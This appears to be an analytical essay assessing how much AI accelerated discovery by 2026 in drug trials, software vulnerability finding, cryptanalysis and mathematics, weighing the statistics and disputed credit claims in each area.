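AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. The table shows the results for 1,000 drugs entering trials if each has a 52% chance of passing phase I, and if each has an 85% chance, with the same pass rates for later stages in both cases.

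| Stage | Chance of passing | Drugs left at 52% | Drugs left at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52% or 85% | 520 | 850 |
| Phase II | 29% | 151 | 247 |
| Phase III | 58% | 87 | 143 |
| Approval | 91% | 80 | 130 |

Overall success rises from 8% to 13%. This result depends on the base rates, and the phase II rate is especially uncertain. ProMarket, an economics publication, puts the industry's normal phase II success rate at about 40%. With that rate, overall success would rise from 11% to 18%.

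Either way, the company would save less money than the higher success rate suggests. In the table, the improvement cuts the number of phase I trials per approved drug from about 13 to about 8, but the company still needs six or seven phase II trials per approval, and the later trials are more expensive. Phase II also has the most room for improvement. Overall success would reach 27% if every drug passed phase II, compared with 15% if every drug passed phase I.

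### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

The 85% in that example comes from real trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reported that 80 to 90% of drugs from companies built around AI succeeded in phase I, compared with a historical range of 40 to 65%. The phase II success rate was about 40%, which is typical.

Both percentages are based on very few drugs. The study found 75 that had entered trials since 2015, but most were still being tested. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports 21 successes out of 24 in phase I and 4 out of 10 in phase II. If these were random samples, the true rates could plausibly be from 68 to 97% for phase I and from 12 to 74% for phase II. So the phase I advantage is probably more than luck, but the phase II result is too uncertain to tell whether AI has helped,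 harmed or made no difference.

The drugs were not a random sample either. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The study also counted repurposed drugs, which people have already taken for other conditions. A fairer comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional one of the same kind.

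*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, gives the usual interpretation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Phase II tests the idea that acting on the target will help patients, and AI has not yet made those ideas more reliable. This interpretation would also fit the finding that AlphaFold's protein structures produced no measurable increase in early drug research.

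Success in phase I can also mean little for patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after phase I despite its good safety record. Several better-known programmes had trouble later. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of such setbacks, Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach did not work well.

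The pipeline has grown since the 2024 study. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a count of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase I. The count was presented at that year's main cancer conference.

The most closely watched AI-designed drug is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. In a phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

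That result is promising, but the trial was small and short for a disease that worsens over years. The phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). AI cannot shorten this stage much, because the trial measures how much lung function patients lose in a year.

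### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Another drug, zasocitinib, is much closer to approval. This pill for the skin disease psoriasis has succeeded in phase III. In two trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In June 2026 it also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, by more than 2.5 to 1 on that measure. Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

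Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began designing Takeda's psoriasis pill around 2016 with a method that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule binds. They did not need AI to find the target, a protein called TYK2, because Bristol Myers Squibb was already developing Sotyktu, a drug approved in 2022, against it. But the press often describes the pill as AI-designed, as BioSpace did in its report of the June result, *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) describes this dispute and concludes that no AI-discovered drug had won full FDA approval by October 2026.

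The FDA does not classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them, so it keeps no official list of "AI drugs". If any substantial use of computation counts, zasocitinib could become the first one approved, in early 2027. If AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule, the leading candidate is rentosertib, which could be approved in about 2030.

The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether AI is a source of invention. Zasocitinib may be an excellent medicine, but it is a better molecule for a known target, and chemists have been producing those with computers for decades. Drugs that meet the stricter definition are still rare. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, of which 67 were AI-discovered molecules and 24 acted on targets that AI had found. These shares, about 1% and 0.4%, are too small for AI to have changed the industry's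 overall record yet, however good the drugs turn out to be.

### Claims of discovery in biology

General-purpose AI models have begun to contribute at the start of drug development. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments. Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness.

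The claim that drew the most attention came on 23 September, when Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, selected some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. It adds that one agent, while checking the DNA beside an odd group of these enzymes, found a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals, although nobody had asked it to look for repeats.

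The new system, which Anthropic's team named ART, is found in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an enzyme, a neighbouring gene and 3 to 21 DNA repeats. Similar repeats are the hallmark of CRISPR, the gene-editing system. Follow-up work led by people showed that cells copy the repeated stretch into short pieces of RNA, as they do with CRISPR. But ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are four to seven times longer. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

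Outside biologists mostly found the result interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's announcement. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the result did not demonstrate gene editing. Others objected to the word "discovery". One biologist argued in a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The long delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes supports this.

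There was also a dispute over who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same system and that he had shared drafts with Claude in private chats. *Media Monitor (2026)* reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from those chats. Mestre says he can't show that the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin also pointed to human direction, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

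If Mestre's account is right, the pattern is more likely to be real, because two groups found it separately or one followed the other. But AI's contribution would then be limited to speed, since a person had already found the pattern without a company's computing resources. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for the same analysis.

The episode partly answers sceptics who asked in spring 2025 why AI models had not found anything new in all the data they had absorbed. An agent given a broad instruction found something its users had not asked for, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called a real shift. But Sudre also said that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and in this case that work has barely begun.

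### The bottleneck argument

Many scientists expect the later stages to hold back the whole process. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, an essay by Blekhman, lists some of the delays that AI hardly affects. Grants take 12 to 18 months from application to award. Mice need many months of breeding before an experiment can start, and ethics boards and legal departments work on their own schedules. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and the 8.4-year figure for a tenfold gain in discovery comes from the same arithmetic.

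The most important reply to this argument is that AI could improve the later stages by choosing better targets. Drugs that act on the right protein are no quicker to test, but fewer of them fail, and by one estimate failures account for about three-quarters of the cost of each new drug. Rentosertib is a test of this idea, though one drug is not enough to confirm or refute it.

AI might also make the tests themselves better or faster. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reviews two approaches that researchers have begun to combine: small devices in which living human cells imitate an organ, and computer models of individual patients. If these approaches predicted patients' responses better than mice do, they would address the weakness that Scannell considers most important. Other researchers use AI to design trials and to run them more efficiently.

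Scannell doubts that AI can do this soon, because AI needs data that closely resemble the problem. If the existing models of Alzheimer's disease are poor guides to what works in patients, an AI system trained on their results will learn the same errors. Better data would help, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and companies have little reason to pay for them. A company can patent a new molecule, but once a trial has shown that a new target works, competitors can pursue that target without having paid for the model that led to it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials based on models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

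This objection is stronger than the simple arithmetic because it explains why the bottleneck may persist even if AI becomes far more capable. It still depends on current data and incentives, which can change. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental results within 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company got most of its speed from having its own animal facility, approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that AI was not the main source of the speed-up, but it also shows that some delays result from how laboratories choose to organise their work rather than from biological limits.

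### More hypotheses than experiments

The bottleneck may already be moving, according to *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

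According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. If a quarter of the seven hours goes on checking, just over five remain, or about 13% of a 40-hour week. If every scientist gained that much time, it would equal about three years of normal growth in human research effort, which has been growing by about 4% a year. That would be useful, but far too little to bring decades of progress forward.

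The survey probably overstates even this. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The growing backlog is also hard to attribute to AI without a comparison group, because cuts to research budgets could also increase it by reducing the number of experiments.

A longer queue of hypotheses is useful only if it contains better ideas, and the survey did not measure their quality. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that many of the hypotheses seem worth considering and that AI may help scientists choose which to test first. However, about half of the scientists said AI had pushed their own work towards safer projects, which could leave the hardest diseases with even less attention.

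## Software vulnerabilities and code-breaking

A drug takes years to test, but a programmer can often confirm a software flaw within hours by running the program and watching it fail. If slow testing limits AI in medicine, AI's effects should appear sooner in software security, and they have. Among the public records of discovery that METR examined, counts of software flaws showed the clearest acceleration in 2026.

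### Listed flaws and exploited flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do something it should not, such as reveal private data. Once the program's maintainers or another recognised body confirm a vulnerability, they give it a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A flaw can have a CVE even if nobody has exploited it. Separate lists, such as the one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), record flaws that attackers have exploited.

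METR compared CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) from all of 2025 with those from 2026 up to the summer. Its figures cover programs including cURL, a free tool for moving data across the internet, and OpenSSL, which handles encryption for many other programs.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to | Yearly pace against 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
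| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, had as many CVEs for 2026 as for all of 2025, or about 1.7 times the 2025 pace. The multiples for cURL and OpenSSL look larger partly because both started from so few CVEs.

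### The cURL record

cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is a pace of about 90 a year, up from 75 in the first half of the year.

The nine flaws of 2025 were above curl's long-run average. Release notes reproduced alongside Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) give a total of 215 security fixes by the end of summer. Subtracting those from 2026 leaves about 170 since 1998, or roughly six a year. At that rate, 81 flaws would have taken 13 or 14 years. By AI Impacts' formula, 2026 was a jump of about 12 years, or 8 if the 2025 rate is the baseline.

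It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. At the 2025 rate, cURL would have had about four flaws by 24 June, so roughly 32 of the 36 were extra. The 15 credited to AI equal a little under half of those. METR says AI accounts for most of the extra flaws, but this is true only if the full-year 2025 count of nine is subtracted from the half-year count of 36. Fourteen of the 15 credits list only an AI security company, not a method.

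Credits for finding flaws probably understate AI's role. On 18 April 2026, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* described a flood of good reports, most of them produced with AI. By the autumn, Stenberg wrote that cURL had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Microsoft credits AI with finding barely 1% of its 2026 flaws, yet in July it told customers to expect more security fixes because AI was helping defenders find problems.

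The number of more serious flaws in cURL grew faster than the total. cURL grades each flaw low, medium, high or critical. Only two of the nine flaws in 2025 were above low, compared with 14 of the 36 in the first part of 2026. But AI is credited in only three of those 14. In October cURL fixed its first high-severity flaw since 2023, along with 21 less severe ones. These are small numbers, and across METR's sources overall, the severe categories grew more slowly than the rest.

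### Money, rules and old mistakes

Companies spent far more on looking for software flaws in 2026. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations up to $100 million of credits to secure software with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. cURL also received donated help from a security engineer at Trail of Bits, who spent a week on its code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them by the time of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026.

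Publicity drew more attention to cURL. On 11 May Stenberg wrote that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in it. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, was among those that then examined the code, and it found six of the 18 flaws that cURL fixed in June, according to Paganini (2026) in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*.

Much of the new money paid for running AI, so the added spending is not an alternative explanation to AI in the way that hiring more human auditors would be. Nobody has published the full cost of the 2026 discoveries, so it is unclear whether researchers now find more or fewer flaws per dollar.

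Changes in reporting are a more serious worry for the national database, whose total would grow if more people registered minor flaws. Looser standards cannot explain cURL's rise, because the same small team decides what counts and has become stricter. When Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

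A third possibility is that AI is working through a backlog of old mistakes. One of the flaws fixed in June had been in cURL for 25 years. If most of the 2026 flaws are similarly old, the number found should fall once the tools have searched the code. It had not fallen by November. cURL confirmed 45 more flaws in about five months after 24 June, even though its maintainers took July off from security reports. A single search that finds nothing also doesn't show that no flaws remain. AISLE says it found six of the ten flaws pending at cURL on 28 August, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

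The low yield of the November scan may be an early sign that the remaining flaws are minor, or it may just reflect the stricter rules. The counts for 2027 and 2028 should help show which. For now, the numbers clearly break from the old trend, and AI is the most likely main cause, but this could still turn out to be a very large one-time clearing of existing flaws.

The cURL project is now limited by how much time people have to assess the reports it receives. Stenberg says invented flaws, which were common in earlier AI reports, had practically vanished by spring 2026, but that a high volume of mostly accurate reports is harder to deal with. Since 26 October, the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help.

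### What Mythos changed, and why attacks lag

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build a working attack on it, called an exploit. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats these as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

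The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of both Mythos and the credits for running it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as widely. cURL is a useful check because other AI tools had already scanned it, and Mythos found only one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, which saves human reviewers time.

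Known attacks have increased much less than known flaws. The security firm VulnCheck, whose report METR quotes, counted 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was on course to modestly exceed its 2025 total.

The delay before attackers use a flaw explains part of the gap, but many of the new flaws may also be of little use to them. Stenberg complains about AI reports on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Defenders also did much of the searching in 2026, and they report what they find so that maintainers can fix it.

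This makes the number of exploited flaws an awkward measure of whether the discoveries mattered. Finding a harmless flaw and finding a dangerous one that is fixed before anyone exploits it both leave that number unchanged, though only the second discovery is worth much.

### HAWK and other ciphers

An enormous number of programs can be searched for vulnerabilities, and many have never been examined closely. Code-breakers work on a much smaller set of encryption and signature methods that specialists have already spent years attacking. A new weakness in one of these methods is rarer than a new software vulnerability and is better evidence of skill.

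HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The usual larger versions are still impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as previously thought.

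Mythos found, developed and checked an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk.

The person guiding the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. Still, the attack built on the work of researchers who had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK.

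Researchers had already broken several candidate schemes during NIST's earlier contest for quantum-resistant standards, including SIKE, which took an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK is new in how little specialist labour it took.

Checking a result can still take people a long time. In a second project, Mythos made the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has 7 of the full cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attack remains far from practical. Mythos took about a week to find the improvement, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could simply run it.

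Anthropic lists its successes but not how many schemes it tried, so its success rate can't be calculated. CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of 191 tasks, provides a partial substitute. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easier tier, and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

The most recent result is also the most theoretical. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind two standards that NIST has adopted. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* cites a review group of 21 independent cryptographers, who said the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. At the key sizes people use, it would take far more computing than the best older attacks, which are also impractical. The group expects improvements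 soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, but it is unclear whether those improvements could ever threaten the standards themselves.

### The factoring record

Code-breaking has one long public record that can show a trend. RSA, an encryption method from 1977, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. In 1991 its inventors' company published a list of such products as a challenge, and people have been factoring larger and larger ones ever since.

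| Number | Size in bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1999 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | early 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

The record for factoring RSA numbers is about two years behind its old trend, even though it was broken twice in 16 days after standing for six years. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with help from its Devin agents, and Steve Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with help from Claude. Between 1999 and 2020, the record grew by 317 bits, or about 15 a year. The two new results together added 67 bits, a little over four years of progress at that rate, but six and a half years had passed since the 2020 record.

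The method was not new. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) says that Lu took existing free software and moved the heaviest parts of the calculation onto graphics chips, with AI agents helping to write and tune the code. The job used about 4,900 chip-days, worth some $414,000, and the main computation took around two weeks. Lu estimates that the most expensive stage cost a tenth of what it would have with the best method previously known to the public.

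That saving is a gain in research productivity, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from AI and how much from the chips. Other researchers were also moving to graphics chips. In July 2026, Januszewski and Heinrichs used 64 of them to factor RSA-155 again with a different method (*CUDA-MPQS*). RSA-260 was already within reach, too. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computing as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible" (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Perhaps nobody had thought it worth the trouble until AI reduced the programming work.

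None of this endangers the 2048-bit keys in common use, because longer keys are much harder to break. In late November a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken those too, but no laboratory has publicly claimed to have done so, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People* (2026).

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in older, 1024-bit RSA keys within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One gets around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Neither result adds a data point to the factoring record, so there is no past trend to compare them with.

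People were making progress on the same keys without AI. In September a team that included Nadia Heninger, who also helped factor RSA-250, showed how to forge certain 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attack took the equivalent of one processor core running for 1,380 years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to a million years to factor such a key, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The team wrote all the code by hand and used no graphics chips. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that the idea dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. Heninger thinks AI and graphics chips would almost certainly make the attack even cheaper.

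## Open problems in mathematics

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof, an argument that a statement must be true or false, and nobody knows beforehand which method will work. Factoring a large number, by contrast, takes a known method and a lot of computing. In October 2025, the best-known claim that AI had solved open problems turned out to be a mistake. By November 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

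Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months. A formal proof lets a computer do most of this work. The author writes every step in a language such as Lean, using definitions and known theorems from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. An AI model can run the checker as it works and correct the steps that fail.

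A formal proof can be far longer than the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines to formalize in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, some of them curiosities and others central to whole fields. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still open.

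The list of open Erdős problems was shrinking before AI solved any of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of these had been solved years earlier and were marked "solved" only when somebody found the old proof.

The first claims that AI had solved open problems also mistook solved problems for open ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Mathematicians pointed out that the model had reproduced solutions from the literature (*OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). On Christmas Day Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof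 of problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price solved problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, with a proof found by GPT-5.2 Pro. A second AI tool checked the proof formally, and nobody could find an earlier solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. Problem 397, another from that month, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

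Two Google DeepMind projects show how rarely these early attempts worked. In January 2026, a team reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. It found four new solutions and nine old ones, a success rate of 1.9%, or 0.6% counting only the new ones. In May, another team reported nine successes in 353 attempts, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

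The mathematician Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine in April that AI models were good at searching long lists for easy problems, tedious work that people do not want to do. He described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

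Experts may spend less time on even a famous problem once it has a reputation for being hard, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, so some "hard" problems may have easy solutions that nobody looked for.

### Six famous results

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a square grid. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that beat the conjectured limit by a fixed power of n. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine outside mathematicians confirmed the proof and wrote a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a top journal without hesitation.

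Few AI results have led to further work by people as quickly as the unit distance result, which people improved within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if the determinant that measures how the map stretches space around each point is a non-zero constant. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to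 find it.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop infinite speeds, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* points out that the 166-page paper contains little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide.

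Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about this research and copying an unusual approach the pair had spent months developing. OpenAI denies having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted, computer-checkable proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force.

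The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some trivial ones, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them exactly on its centre line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of the zeros lie on the line, and by early 2026 the proven share had risen to about 41.6%. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2% in August. At the average pace between 1974 and early 2026, that gain would have taken about 160 years.

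On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within a week. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

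The two latest results are days old. The decades-old invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a kind of space used in quantum mechanics) maps some smaller, non-trivial closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample from an internal model. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

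The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. It was the main version still unsettled after Grigori Perelman proved the original, three-dimensional conjecture in 2002–2003. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December by constructing "exotic" spheres, and the main result has a Lean proof.

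In five of these six cases, AI settled the question by constructing an object, such as an arrangement of points or an unusual sphere. The sixth, the Riemann hypothesis, required a proof that something holds without exception. A much larger set of results from October does not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding strange examples, although these six cases might suggest it.

### OpenAI's October release

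On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, each of which can include consequences or alternative proofs of one result, so the number of papers is a poor measure of what the model achieved. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, a figure that AI companies don't usually disclose.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. They report that OpenAI claimed a full solution in 63% of the groups and a solution of special cases in another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%, so the success rate depends on which of these results count as successes.

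| What counts as a success | Groups | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution claimed | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The figure in the first row could be too low, because the model may have solved problems that OpenAI left out. The company published only the papers it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%. A success rate depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as the model's ability, so neither figure means much without the list of problems.

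Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement, so the model did much more than search for strange examples.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If each of these 17 proofs belongs to a different group, just under 5% of the groups are affected. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, but four days is too short to find every mistake. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof.

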